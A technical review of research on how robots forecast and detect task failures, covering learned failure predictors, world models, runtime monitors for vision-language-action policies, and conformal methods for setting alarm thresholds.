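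### Predicting failures in untested conditions

In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) try to predict failures of robot arms in conditions that nobody has tested. They first run the arm's policy under various conditions, such as different table colours, objects and lighting, and record whether each run succeeds. A neural network then turns the image and a short text description of each run into 512 numbers, which act as coordinates. They train the network to place runs with the same outcome close together and runs with different outcomes far apart.

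Next, a reinforcement-learning agent searches this space for failures. For every point the agent visits, the program looks up the nearest recorded rollout and assumes the same outcome, so no robot or simulator runs at this stage. The agent gets a higher reward for failures close to recorded rollouts and a penalty for revisiting the same point. After training, the agent's preferences among conditions rank them by how likely each is to cause a failure.

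In a test with 500 pairs of one success and one failure, RoboMD ranked the two correctly 80.7% of the time, averaged over three simulated tasks. The best vision-language model tested, GPT-4o with five worked examples, scored 54.3%, close to chance. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so this result is weak evidence about current vision-language models. On conditions absent from its training, RoboMD was right 61 to 80% of the time, depending on the task.

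RoboMD's predictions were also useful for retraining. Fine-tuning a simulated lifting policy on the failures that RoboMD ranked highest raised its accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8%, using 1.3 gigabytes of data. Fine-tuning on all known failures raised it to 85.5% and used 9.0 gigabytes.

But RoboMD's search can only find failures that resemble recorded ones, because it takes every outcome from a recorded rollout. Sagar and colleagues chose the initial conditions based on prior observations and knowledge of what often causes trouble. So someone still has to think of varying the lighting before the method can predict that a new shade of light will cause a failure.

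Every simulated search has a similar limit. Dawson and colleagues say that RADIUM cannot predict failures that the simulator doesn't model, such as loose cables and dropped data packets. Estimated accident rates are open to question too. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that they are meaningful only if the simulated traffic is realistic. They modelled other drivers' behaviour from recordings of human traffic, which don't show how people drive around an autonomous car.

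### Judging the task at hand

A search in simulation might show that dim light is dangerous, but the robot still has to work out whether the kitchen it is in is too dim. The easiest check is whether the camera image looks unfamiliar. Sagar and colleagues caution that detecting unfamiliar images is a different problem from predicting failure, since many unfamiliar scenes are harmless and robots also fail in familiar ones.

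Introspective perception predicts failure directly. In *Introspective Perception* (2016), Shreyansh Daftry and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from a camera image how likely a drone's vision system was to fail on it. Sadegh Rabiee and Joydeep Biswas later applied the idea to obstacle detection on ground robots. They generated the training labels automatically by comparing the vision system's output with that of a more reliable depth sensor. These methods produce a score for the image, or for part of it, with no guarantee that the score is accurate. Rabiee and colleagues have since used such predictions to plan routes that avoid places where a robot's vision is likely to fail.

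These methods assess only perception. *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (Tyler Frasca and Matthias Scheutz, 2022) describes how a robot can estimate its chance of completing a whole task. The robot simulates the possible results step by step, using a description of the task and a model of how its actions usually turn out. It then reports its probability of success, the step at which it is most likely to fail, and how long the task should take.

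Suppose a task has four steps, with success probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.97. If the steps are independent, the robot will complete the task 81% of the time, and about half of its failures will happen at the third step. A person can use this forecast to make the third step easier or take it over. In practice the steps are seldom independent. For example, a poor grasp makes the next movement harder. Frasca and Scheutz therefore track the range of states each step could result in. Causal Bayesian networks, which robots also use to explain failures, can produce similar forecasts.

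The estimate has no formal guarantee and is only as good as the model of the actions. It also goes out of date once the task begins. In later work by Nicholas Conlon and colleagues, the robot repeats its assessment during the task if its observations differ too much from its predictions.

Alec Farid and colleagues offered a guarantee in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, also from 2022. Their predictor takes the robot's observations so far and outputs whether the policy will fail. The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a predictor can do on new environments than on the $N$ environments used to train it. In a standard form, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

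$$\text{error on new environments} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{KL + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $KL$ measures how far training has moved the predictor from a starting point that the engineers chose without looking at the training data. With 10,000 environments, a $KL$ of 5 and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is 0.027. A predictor that is wrong in 10% of the training environments will then be wrong in at most 12.7% of new ones, with 99% confidence.

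Farid and colleagues also derived separate limits on missed failures and false alarms, so that engineers can accept more of one to reduce the other. In tests with a drone and a robot arm, the actual error rates were close to these limits. The guarantee assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments, so it does not cover a robot that moves from a laboratory to a home.

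### Robots that ask for help

Two of Farid's co-authors, Allen Ren and Anirudha Majumdar, later worked on KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan. *Robots That Ask For Help*, the 2023 paper that introduced KnowNo, deals with instructions such as "put the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. The language model writes several possible next steps as a multiple-choice question, and the program adds an option for "none of these". The program then keeps every option to which the model assigns a probability above a threshold. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out, but if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

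For instance, the language model might assign a probability of 0.50 to the plastic bowl and 0.40 to the metal one. Both are above a threshold of 0.15, so both remain and the robot asks the person to choose. KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses past examples to keep the error rate on new examples within a chosen limit, provided the new examples are drawn in the same way. If the engineers choose an error rate of 15%, the remaining options will include a correct one in at least 85% of new tasks. If the person then always chooses correctly, the robot will have the right plan at least as often.

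The guarantee holds even if the language model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then has to ask more often. In the later paper *Introspective Planning* (2024), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues try to reduce the number of questions by giving the language model examples of careful reasoning about similar tasks. These examples make its uncertainty match the real ambiguity of the instruction more closely. They keep the statistical guarantee and report fewer unnecessary questions.

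KnowNo can keep the robot from microwaving the metal bowl but not from dropping the plastic one, because its guarantee covers only the plan and assumes that the robot can execute it. This is a serious limitation, since planning caused only about a fifth of the failures in Wang and colleagues' household tests, and ambiguous instructions can explain only some of those planning failures.

### World models that expect success

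A world model could in principle predict that a robot's planned actions will drop a bowl, and the robot could then reject those actions. This works only if the model predicts failure when the actions would fail.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found that current world models often don't foresee failures. They changed the actions in successful demonstrations from some point onwards, for example by loosening the grip, tilting the wrist or releasing the object early, and then carried out the changed actions to see which failed. These are called counterfactual failures because they show what would have happened if the robot had acted differently from the same starting point.

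The Cosmos Policy model outputs a value that is supposed to be higher for actions that will succeed. On tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tests, the released model gave a value above 0.5 to 79% of the failing action sequences in one group. Its average value was 0.603 for successes and 0.601 for failures.

One possible reason is that training data usually contain only one course of action for each situation. Xu and colleagues prove that a model can then fit all the outcomes in its data by learning which situations end well and ignoring the actions. The proof doesn't establish that real models do this, but it suggests adding examples in which the same situation leads to success after one action and failure after another. A model can fit such data only by taking the action into account.

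The CureWM method therefore continues training the model on the counterfactual failures and on changed action sequences that still succeeded. After this training, the share of failing sequences with a value above 0.5 fell to 30% in the main version, and to between 30% and 43% across four separately trained versions. Training on the policy's own failures helped much less. With 140 failures from each source, the average gap between the values for successes and failures was 0.124 after training on counterfactual failures and 0.014 after training on the policy's own. However, the test failures were also counterfactuals of the same types, which probably favoured CureWM.

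Xu and colleagues also tested the approach on a physical robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. They used Ctrl-World, a model that predicts video, and counted a prediction as success-like if its final image was closer to a recording of the successful attempt than to one of the failed attempt. After further training on successes alone, the model made success-like predictions for 27 of 30 failing action sequences (90%), compared with 10 of 30 (33%) with CureWM.

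Human ratings support the improvement but not the exact figures. Three people rated predicted videos from the first 15 failing sequences without knowing which model had produced them. By majority vote, they found no successes in CureWM's predictions, although the image comparison had classed six as success-like. For the model before repair, they found eight successes, while the image comparison had found 13. The repair also seems fairly specific to the task, since the results do not establish that training on the cup helps with picking up a cube.

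A low rate of success-like predictions for failing sequences can be misleading on its own, because a model that predicts failure for almost everything will also have a low rate. The released Cosmos Policy did this on a different group of LIBERO tasks, where it gave a value above 0.5 to only 2.5% of failing sequences and 0.3% of successful ones. CureWM barely changed this.

### Videos of impossible tasks

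Some video models predict from an image and a written instruction, without being given the robot's actions. *RoboTrustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 1,207 pairs of images and instructions. Some of the instructions were impossible, such as moving a white cup when the scene had none. A trustworthy model would leave the scene unchanged, but the models often added a white cup to the scene and showed the robot moving it.

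Human raters scored a sample of the videos from 0 to 1 on how fully they showed the task being completed. Kling-v2.6, the strongest model overall, scored 0.84 on ordinary tasks and 0.73 on impossible ones. The other six scored between 0.38 and 0.63 on the impossible tasks, but a lower score does not necessarily mean that a model recognised that the task was impossible. Wan2.2, which scored lowest on these, also scored only 0.41 on difficult but possible tasks.

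Among videos in which raters considered the task largely complete, those of impossible tasks looked less realistic, and the objects and robot arm matched the original scene less well. A robot would need an automatic way to spot these clues. Li and colleagues tried GPT-5.4 as a judge and found that it agreed fairly well with people about whether a task appeared complete, but less well about the physical details and scene changes that would reveal an invented cup.

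### From better forecasts to fewer failures

A forecast prevents a failure only if somebody acts on it. The RADIUM and RoboMD studies retrained policies on the predicted failures and then measured performance again, which gives some evidence of prevention. Li and colleagues tested only videos, so their scores do not show how an invented cup in a video would affect a robot's decisions.

A rough calculation suggests that CureWM's predictions, though improved, are still far from a usable warning. On the LIBERO tasks where it worked best, it missed 30% of failures and raised false alarms on 38% of successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.66. The repaired policy succeeded in about 95% of attempts. If the policy's own failures were as easy to predict as the counterfactual ones, a robot that refused to act whenever the model predicted failure would avoid about 36 failures in 1,000 attempts, but it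 would also refuse about 360 attempts that would have succeeded.

The physical arm could not have used the image comparison this way, because the comparison needs recordings of how the attempt turned out. Other systems use a world model's internal features to detect failures during a task.

Repairing the predictions can also make the robot worse at its tasks. Cosmos Policy both chooses actions and predicts outcomes, so training it on failures can affect both. In RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, one version of the repair improved the predictions but reduced success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17, and at closing double doors from 30 to 23. With four times as much training, success recovered to 26 for the drawer and 29 for the doors. Preventing the model from imitating the actions in failed attempts also helped, but the predictions then improved less.

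Xu and colleagues also tried the most direct use of a better forecast, having the robot consider several possible action sequences and carry out the one with the highest predicted value. They found no statistically significant improvement in task success. A benefit would have been hard to detect on tasks like the drawer and the doors, where the original model already succeeded in 58 of 60 attempts.

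## How does a robot notice that it is failing?

Some attempts fail whatever the robot forecasts beforehand, so the robot also has to notice a failure in time to stop. Robots that follow an explicit plan can use classical execution monitoring. Every action in the plan has preconditions, which must hold before the action starts, and expected effects, which must hold once it ends. Before the robot picks up a bowl, for example, its gripper must be empty and the bowl must be within reach. Afterwards, the gripper must be holding the bowl. The robot checks these conditions in turn and reports a failure if one is false.

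Such a report is easy to act on because it identifies the step and the condition. If the gripper has closed but is still empty, the robot can try the grasp again. But a robot can only check what its sensors can measure, which is why the robot in Steinbauer-Wagner and colleagues' example carried on after dropping its workpiece. Somebody also has to write the conditions, unless the robot learns them from data, as in Sliwowski and Lee's *ConditionNET* (2025), which is listed in *awesome-robot-failure-management*.

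A learned policy outputs one short sequence of movements after another, with nothing to mark where "pick up" ends and "put down" begins, so engineers have no steps to attach conditions to. They can check whether the whole task worked, but only at the end. Checking each image for signs of trouble is also hard, because the same image can mean different things at different points in the task. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foresight* that an object lying on the table is normal before a grasp, evidence of a missed grasp after the robot has tried to lift it, and correct after the robot has put it down.

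### Scores instead of conditions

Monitors for learned policies compute a failure score at every decision and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold, which engineers usually set from the scores of successful rollouts. The monitors differ mainly in what they compute the score from, but also in whether they need recordings of failures, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect.

Balanced accuracy ignores when an alarm comes, so several studies also report time-weighted accuracy:

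$$\text{TWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{i \in \text{detected}}\left(1-\frac{t_i}{T_i}\right) + \frac{N_{\text{quiet}}}{N_{\text{succ}}}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of the first alarm in failed rollout $i$, $T_i$ is the length of that rollout, and $N_{\text{quiet}}$ is the number of successful rollouts without an alarm. A monitor that detects every failure halfway through and never raises a false alarm scores 0.75. A monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every rollout scores 0.50, and so does one that never raises an alarm. Another common measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failed rollout a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.50 is chance level.

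Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO-10, a set of ten longer tasks from the LIBERO simulator, and from two VLAs. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time and always gives the same action for the same input. π0 turns random noise into a sequence of actions, so it can produce different plans for the same input. *REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) both report results for several older monitors on these policies. Their figures may understate what the older monitors can do, because both teams were comparing them with a new method of their own and had to adapt some of them to policies the original designers had not used.

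### Plans that disagree

Suppose a policy plans ten movements, carries out the first five and then plans again. The second half of the old plan and the first half of the new one cover the same moments. If the two differ a lot, the policy is behaving erratically. Sentinel, which Agia, Sinha and colleagues introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), treats a large difference as a warning. Because the policy's plans are partly random, Sentinel samples many versions of each plan and computes a statistical distance between the two sets over the moments they share. It needs successful rollouts to set the threshold for a warning, but no failures.

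Liu and colleagues found that this score caught 94% of π0's failures on LIBERO-10. However, its balanced accuracy was only 0.578, which implies false alarms on about 78% of successful rollouts. Its balanced accuracy was higher, at 0.721, on a physical two-armed robot that stacked plates.

A policy can also fail without changing its plan. The robot that threw away a thermos instead of a water bottle could have planned the same smooth movement throughout. To catch such failures, Sentinel has a second monitor, in which a VLM judges whether the task is progressing.

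### Unfamiliar inputs and scattered actions

FAIL-Detect (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) looks for observations unlike those in successful rollouts. Its LogpZO score comes from a network trained to turn observations from successful rollouts into noise that follows a bell curve. The network places familiar observations near the centre of the curve and unfamiliar ones far from it, and the distance from the centre gives the score. An older alternative, random network distillation, trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The training uses only successful rollouts, so the imitation is worse on unfamiliar inputs, and the size of the error is the score.

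Neither LogpZO nor random network distillation needs examples of failure. On LIBERO-10, Liu and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.862 for LogpZO with π0, but only 0.531 with OpenVLA. Random network distillation scored 0.874 with π0 and 0.715 with OpenVLA. Detecting unfamiliar scenes is not the same as detecting failures, so Sagar and colleagues' caution about pre-task checks also applies to both scores.

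FIPER, by Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), tries to reduce false alarms by requiring a second sign of trouble. It combines random network distillation with a measure of how widely the policy's sampled actions scatter. FIPER divides the space around the gripper into cells and computes the entropy of the sampled positions,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in cell $c$. If all the samples fall in one cell, the entropy is zero. If they divide evenly among four cells, it is 1.39. FIPER raises an alarm only if the input is unfamiliar and the actions scatter, and it too needs only successful rollouts.

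The double requirement makes FIPER less likely to raise an alarm. On OpenVLA, it had the highest balanced accuracy (0.808) of the monitors that Liu and colleagues compared, and it raised false alarms on only about 7% of successful runs. But its alarms came very late. The result also depends on scatter that Liu and colleagues had to generate artificially, because OpenVLA normally produces one fixed action.

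### Changing the policy slightly

Scattered actions don't always mean that a policy is in trouble. If a robot can grasp a bowl equally well from the left or the right, its sampled plans will divide between the two. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, try to measure something else, namely how firmly the training data determined the policy's action. They make four copies of the policy, add small random changes to some of the weights in each, and give the original and the copies the same input and the same random noise. If training determined the action firmly, all five versions should produce nearly the same movement. The score is

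$$u_t = \frac{1}{Hd}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\text{Var}_k\left[a^{(k)}_{t+h,\,j}\right]$$

which is the variance of the planned actions across the five versions $k$, averaged over the $H$ steps of the plan and the $d$ numbers that describe each action. The monitor smooths the score over the latest five decisions. The robot itself always follows the original policy.

This method needs no training, only some successful rollouts to set the threshold. Lee and Har tested it with the policy π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, their positions or the surroundings in LIBERO tasks. Across 6,000 rollouts, it had the highest average AUROC and balanced accuracy of the five methods they compared. When they moved the objects in tasks about spatial relations, the policy succeeded 43.8% of the time, and the method's AUROC was 0.961. Sampling several actions from the unchanged policy raised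 alarms slightly earlier and had an AUROC of 0.943, so the method's benefit was small in that test.

In another group of tasks with moved objects, the policy succeeded only 21.0% of the time and the monitor's AUROC fell to 0.640. Lee and Har mention earlier findings that VLAs sometimes ignore the instruction and confidently repeat memorised movements. If the policy had reached for the object's old position, the slightly altered copies might well have done the same, and their disagreement would have stayed low.

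### Reading the policy's hidden states

A policy's neural network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called hidden states, as it turns an image into an action. SAFE, by Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), trains a small network to predict failure from these hidden states. It needs recordings of both successful and failed rollouts, with one outcome label per rollout. With π0 on LIBERO-10, SAFE's simpler version had a balanced accuracy of 0.869 in Liu and colleagues' tests and 0.870 in Park and colleagues' tests on tasks it had trained on.

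SAFE labels every moment of a failed rollout as a failure, which is misleading when part of the rollout went well. For example, if a robot has to put a carrot in a bowl and picks up the carrot perfectly but misses the bowl, the good grasp is also labeled a failure. People could mark when each rollout went wrong, but an expert would have to spend time on every recording.

Park and colleagues designed Hide-and-Seek to find these moments from whole-rollout labels. It also reads hidden states, and its training penalises two things. The first penalty compares a failed rollout with a successful one, using only the highest score in each:

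$$L_{\text{inter}} = \max\left(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{succ}}\right)$$

With a margin $m$ of 1.0, a failed rollout that peaks at 0.7 and a successful one that peaks at 0.4 give a penalty of 0.7. Training reduces the penalty by raising the first peak and lowering the second. The network doesn't have to give the good grasp a high score, because only the peak affects the penalty. Giving high scores to behavior that also appears in successful rollouts, such as a brief hesitation, doesn't help because it raises both peaks.

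The second penalty applies to the scores within a failed rollout. Hide-and-Seek treats the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure, and requires the average score from that point on to exceed the average before it by a margin. If the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, the failure starts at the third score, and the averages before and after the start are 0.15 and 0.65. This works only when the scores already give some indication of failure, so training begins with the first penalty alone. Without the first penalty, balanced accuracy was about 0.6 or lower.

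On tasks the network had trained on, Hide-and-Seek reached a balanced accuracy of 0.852 with OpenVLA and 0.885 with π0. It beat SAFE's best version by 0.03 or less, which is within the variation between training runs. A controlled comparison gives stronger evidence that better labels help. When Park and colleagues copied each rollout's label to every moment in it and kept everything else the same, balanced accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points with both policies.

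The method also seems to locate the start of failures reasonably well. With OpenVLA, it placed the start on average 41.7% of the way through the rollout, compared with 40.1% for GPT-5.2, which was given the full videos. The averages could be this close even if the two disagreed on individual rollouts. Four researchers checked GPT-5.2's answers for 76 failures and agreed with them in 90.7% of their ratings, but seeing the answers first may have influenced their judgment.

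The score can also help choose actions. Park and colleagues had π0 generate several plans at each decision and execute the one with the lowest failure score, which raised its success rate from 83.4% to 87.4%.

### Reading a world model's predictions

Xu and colleagues showed that world models often predict success for actions that will fail. Foresight and FARM get around this by feeding the world model's internal description of the predicted state into a second network, which learns from labelled successes and failures which descriptions tend to precede failure. The second network can therefore detect a failure even when the world model's prediction is wrong, as long as the error is recognisable.

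Zhang and colleagues built Foresight on V-JEPA 2, a video model whose image-processing part they left unchanged. They trained a new part to predict how the scene will change under the policy's planned actions. A Transformer then computes the failure score from all the predictions so far in the rollout. On four household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, where successful attempts averaged 8,557 simulation steps, Foresight detected failures of a version of π0.5 with a balanced accuracy of 0.78. The best of the other methods had 0.64. For every method, Zhang and colleagues reported the threshold setting that worked best in cross-validation, which probably inflates these accuracies. Foresight's lead was smaller in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold (0.76 to 0.72).

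Foresight's results also support the point about the object on the table. On physical robots, a version that scored each moment separately performed near chance, while the version with access to the rollout's history had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.93 in three of the four combinations of robot and policy.

*FARM* tests how much information about failure a world model already contains without further training. Pei, Luo and colleagues (2026) froze an existing model, VLA-JEPA, and trained only a tiny network of 33,985 parameters to read failure from VLA-JEPA's internal state. A rollout's score is the highest failure score so far, so one brief sign of trouble is enough to raise it. Across seven simulated tasks, the AUROC was 0.857 on rollouts that the network had not trained on, ranging from 0.771 to 0.962 between tasks.

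Pei and colleagues cut all the rollouts of each task to the same length before scoring them. Otherwise, a network could learn to detect long rollouts instead of failures, because failed attempts often run until time is up. They also found that most of the information was already in the data before the world model's predictor ran. A readout trained on the predictor's input had an AUROC of 0.831.

### From visible failure to the next action

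A monitor that looks only at the current image can't react to a bad action until its effects become visible. Liu and colleagues designed ReAP to judge the action as well. They first train a detector that takes the current camera images, compresses them into a short list of numbers $z_t$, and turns these into a risk score. Its training data are successes and failures with whole-rollout labels. Successful rollouts have a target risk of zero throughout. In failed rollouts of $T$ steps, the target rises in a straight line,

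$$y_t = \frac{t}{T-1}$$

so the early moments, which often look normal, count less than the late ones. This is cruder than Hide-and-Seek's search, since a robot may fail at the beginning or only at the end, but it gave much earlier alarms than labelling every moment as a failure.

Liu and colleagues then freeze the detector and train a predictor. The predictor takes $z_t$ and the policy's proposed actions and estimates what $z$ will be after those actions. The frozen detector scores this estimate the same way it would score a real image. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current risk or the predicted risk is too high.

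With π0 on LIBERO-10, ReAP had the highest time-weighted accuracy of the monitors compared, at 0.780, and its balanced accuracy of 0.865 was about level with the best. On the physical robot, its balanced accuracy was 0.713 for folding cloth, 0.800 for picking up cubes and 0.900 for stacking plates, with 40 test rollouts per task. The alarms did not stop the robot, so these tests don't show whether the warnings came early enough to prevent failures.

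The predictor's value depended on the policy. In one run with OpenVLA, the predictor alone caught 58 of 75 failures with 13 false alarms. The detector caught four more but raised eight more false alarms. In the same run with π0, the predictor caught 42 of 60 failures, and the detector caught nine more and raised only one more false alarm.

Liu and colleagues showed that the proposed action matters to ReAP's predictions. When they replaced it with one from another rollout of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665. It is less clear that ReAP works by looking ahead. For OpenVLA, it predicts only one control step ahead. For π0, balanced accuracy stayed between 0.826 and 0.837 whether it predicted 1 step ahead or 30. The proposed action may therefore help mainly by indicating what the policy is doing now.

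A predictor trained with the actions blanked out scored only 0.603. But the detector, which never receives actions, scored 0.744 from the same images, so some of the blanked predictor's drop in score must come from how it was trained. The drop therefore overstates how much the actions contribute.

### Asking whether the task is progressing

A VLM can compare what the robot is doing with its instructions, without needing recordings of the robot's earlier attempts. Park and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small VLM, the images up to the current moment and asked it to judge success or failure. With OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, its balanced accuracy was 0.712, compared with 0.843 for Hide-and-Seek. They counted a rollout as a failure if the VLM judged any single frame to be one, which makes false alarms likely over a long rollout. A larger model, or a rule that required failure judgements on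 several frames, might do better.

Liu and colleagues tested a more specialised model, RoboMeter, which estimates how much of a task the robot has completed. They fine-tuned it on their recorded rollouts and raised an alarm when progress fell too far behind that of successful attempts. This method had a balanced accuracy of 0.739 with OpenVLA and 0.831 with π0, almost the same as ReAP's image detector. RoboMeter estimated fairly high progress in some failed rollouts, apparently because it missed small visual details. For example, a gripper that closes a centimetre short of a bowl looks much like one that has grasped it.

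### New tasks and new policies

Most monitors get worse on tasks absent from their training data. Park and colleagues held back three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. With OpenVLA, the balanced accuracy of LogpZO fell from 0.658 on familiar tasks to 0.545 on new ones. SAFE's best version fell from 0.823 to 0.775, and Hide-and-Seek from 0.852 to 0.834. On VLABench, another simulator, Hide-and-Seek fell further, from 0.856 to 0.713. On a physical arm it scored 0.914 and 0.972 on new tasks, though each figure comes from 40 rollouts of a single task.

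Liu and colleagues also held back three LIBERO-10 tasks with OpenVLA, and found much smaller differences between methods. All six methods scored between 0.592 and 0.677 on the new tasks. SAFE's simpler version scored 0.653, compared with 0.775 in Park and colleagues' test. The two teams used different rollouts, training labels and threshold settings. If one monitor's score can differ by 0.12 on the same benchmark and policy, scores from different benchmarks are very weak evidence of which monitor is better.

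How easily a monitor can be used with a new policy depends mainly on what it needs from that policy. SAFE and Hide-and-Seek use hidden states, which differ from one policy to the next. They get 4,096 numbers per step from OpenVLA and 1,024 from π0, so engineers have to train a new monitor for each. Sentinel's consistency score and FIPER need a policy that can produce several plans for the same input. Lee and Har's method needs access to the policy's weights, which a company may not release.

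Monitors that use only images and proposed actions can be easier to transfer to another policy. Liu and colleagues trained ReAP on OpenVLA's rollouts and tested it on π0. Its balanced accuracy was 0.818, compared with 0.865 when they trained it on π0 itself. Training on π0 and testing on OpenVLA lowered it from 0.770 to 0.676. RoboMeter did about as well as ReAP when transferred from π0 to OpenVLA, and slightly worse from OpenVLA to π0. Foresight uses the same kind of input, so its design also suits new policies, but engineers still have to train its predictor and detector on each new dataset.

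### Delay and computing cost

Liu and colleagues measured each alarm's delay from the start of the failure, as labeled by a VLM. With OpenVLA, FIPER's alarms were late by 49% of the rollout on average, or about 260 steps of a 535-step attempt. SAFE's simpler version was late by 5%, and ReAP was early by 8%. Park and colleagues used a different VLM to label when failures began, and found that Hide-and-Seek's alarms came 2 to 8% early on average.

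A monitor can raise alarms early without being good at predicting failure. With π0, Sentinel's consistency score also raised its alarms early, on average 8% of the rollout before the failure began. But it raised alarms in most successful rollouts too, so many of its early detections may have been luck. These averages also leave out the failures a monitor missed, so a monitor that catches only the obvious ones can look fast.

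The computing time a monitor adds depends mainly on how often it runs a large model. In Liu and colleagues' measurements on one graphics processor, π0.5 took 67 milliseconds to produce a plan. SAFE's simpler version added no measurable time, because it uses hidden states that the policy computes anyway. LogpZO added about 10 milliseconds and ReAP's predictor 14. Sentinel's consistency score and FIPER each added about 157, because they sample 32 plans instead of one. Lee and Har's method computes five plans per decision.

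World models can also take a lot of computing time. Foresight takes 184 milliseconds per decision on a more recent processor, on top of the policy's own time. Pei and colleagues report 0.23 milliseconds for FARM, but that covers only its tiny network, not the world model that supplies the network's input. FARM therefore adds little computing time only if the robot already runs such a model for another purpose.

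The VLM in Park and colleagues' test took 2.3 seconds per judgement. In that time, a gripper moving at 10 centimetres per second would travel 23 centimetres, far enough to knock the bowl off the table. A VLM that slow can still detect that a robot has made no progress for a minute, which is roughly how Sentinel uses its VLM.

### Confident mistakes

The hardest failures to notice are those in which the policy steadily does the wrong thing. Pei and colleagues point out that a policy can stay confident and consistent while the task makes no progress. In the thermos example, successive plans agree, the sampled actions are close together, and a kitchen with a thermos in it is a familiar scene. If the policy strongly tends to grasp whatever stands in that place, small changes to its weights won't produce disagreement either. Every monitor that relies on uncertainty or unfamiliarity could therefore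 give this rollout a low score.

Monitors trained on failures have a better chance, because they don't rely on the policy being uncertain. SAFE and Hide-and-Seek might learn what hidden states look like when a policy has picked the wrong object, and Park and colleagues show one such failure that Hide-and-Seek detected. This works only if the training data includes similar failures and the hidden states reflect the mistake. A policy that mistakes the thermos for a bottle may have the same hidden states as one that has correctly found a bottle.

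ReAP and Foresight also don't receive the instruction. Suppose a robot is told to put the thermos in the trash in one rollout and the bottle in another, but throws away the same object both times. The images and actions can be identical, although one rollout is a success and the other a failure. A monitor that receives only those inputs can't tell the two apart, however much data it is trained on. A VLM does receive the instruction, so it could detect the mismatch if it can tell a thermos from a bottle in the robot's camera image.

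## When should the alarm sound, and what does its guarantee cover?

Somebody has to choose the threshold score at which a monitor stops the robot. If the threshold is too low, the monitor interrupts attempts that would have succeeded, and if it is too high, the robot continues until it has failed. Many recent monitors set the threshold by conformal prediction, which KnowNo also uses to decide when to ask for help. This method needs only successful rollouts and provides a guarantee about false alarms.

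### A threshold from 19 successes

Suppose engineers record 19 successful rollouts and note the monitor's highest score in each. They are willing to accept alarms on 10% of successes, so they sort the 19 scores and use the 18th smallest as the threshold. This method is called split conformal prediction because it keeps these calibration rollouts separate from the monitor's training data.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If a 20th successful rollout comes from the same conditions as the original 19, its highest score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places when all 20 highest scores are sorted from lowest to highest. It triggers an alarm only if its highest score is above the 18th smallest of the original 19, which puts it in 19th or 20th place. The chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%.

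Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, give the general rule. With $n$ successes and an accepted false alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of the highest scores, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

On average, at most a share $\alpha$ of new successes will then trigger an alarm. This limit holds if new successes are exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that every ordering of the rollouts is equally likely. It doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or how well they indicate failure. The limit applies to a whole rollout, however many decisions it contains, because each rollout contributes only its highest score.

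The "+1" matters when there are few rollouts. With ten successes and a 10% limit on false alarms, the formula sets the threshold at the tenth smallest score, which a new success exceeds 9% of the time. Without the "+1", the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which a new success exceeds 2 times in 11, or 18% of the time. With eight successes, the formula requires a ninth score that doesn't exist, so no threshold can guarantee the 10% limit. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the correction and accordingly describes its error level as approximate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also uses the plain 0.9 quantile of the highest scores, which makes little difference if the calibration set is large.

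### Thresholds that change during a rollout

A constant threshold works badly if scores normally rise as a task goes on. SAFE's simpler version adds up its outputs over time, so its score climbs even when the robot succeeds. A constant threshold has to allow for the high scores at the end, so it may miss a score near the beginning that is unusually high for that point in the task. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), the paper that introduced FIPER, calls a constant threshold simple but conservative.

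Functional conformal prediction produces a threshold that follows the usual course of the scores. In Zhang and colleagues' version, engineers first compute the mean $\mu_t$ and the spread $\sigma_t$ of the successful scores at each moment $t$. For each calibration rollout $i$, they then find the largest amount by which its score $s_t^{(i)}$ rose above the mean, measured in units of the spread:

$$R_i = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(i)} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

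If $\hat{q}$ is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of these numbers, the threshold at time $t$ is

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + \hat{q}\,\sigma_t$$

Suppose scores from successful runs average 0.2 early in the task, with a spread of 0.05, and 0.6 near the end, with a spread of 0.1. If $\hat{q}$ is 2, the threshold is 0.3 early on and 0.8 near the end. A score of 0.5 then triggers an alarm early in the task but not near the end.

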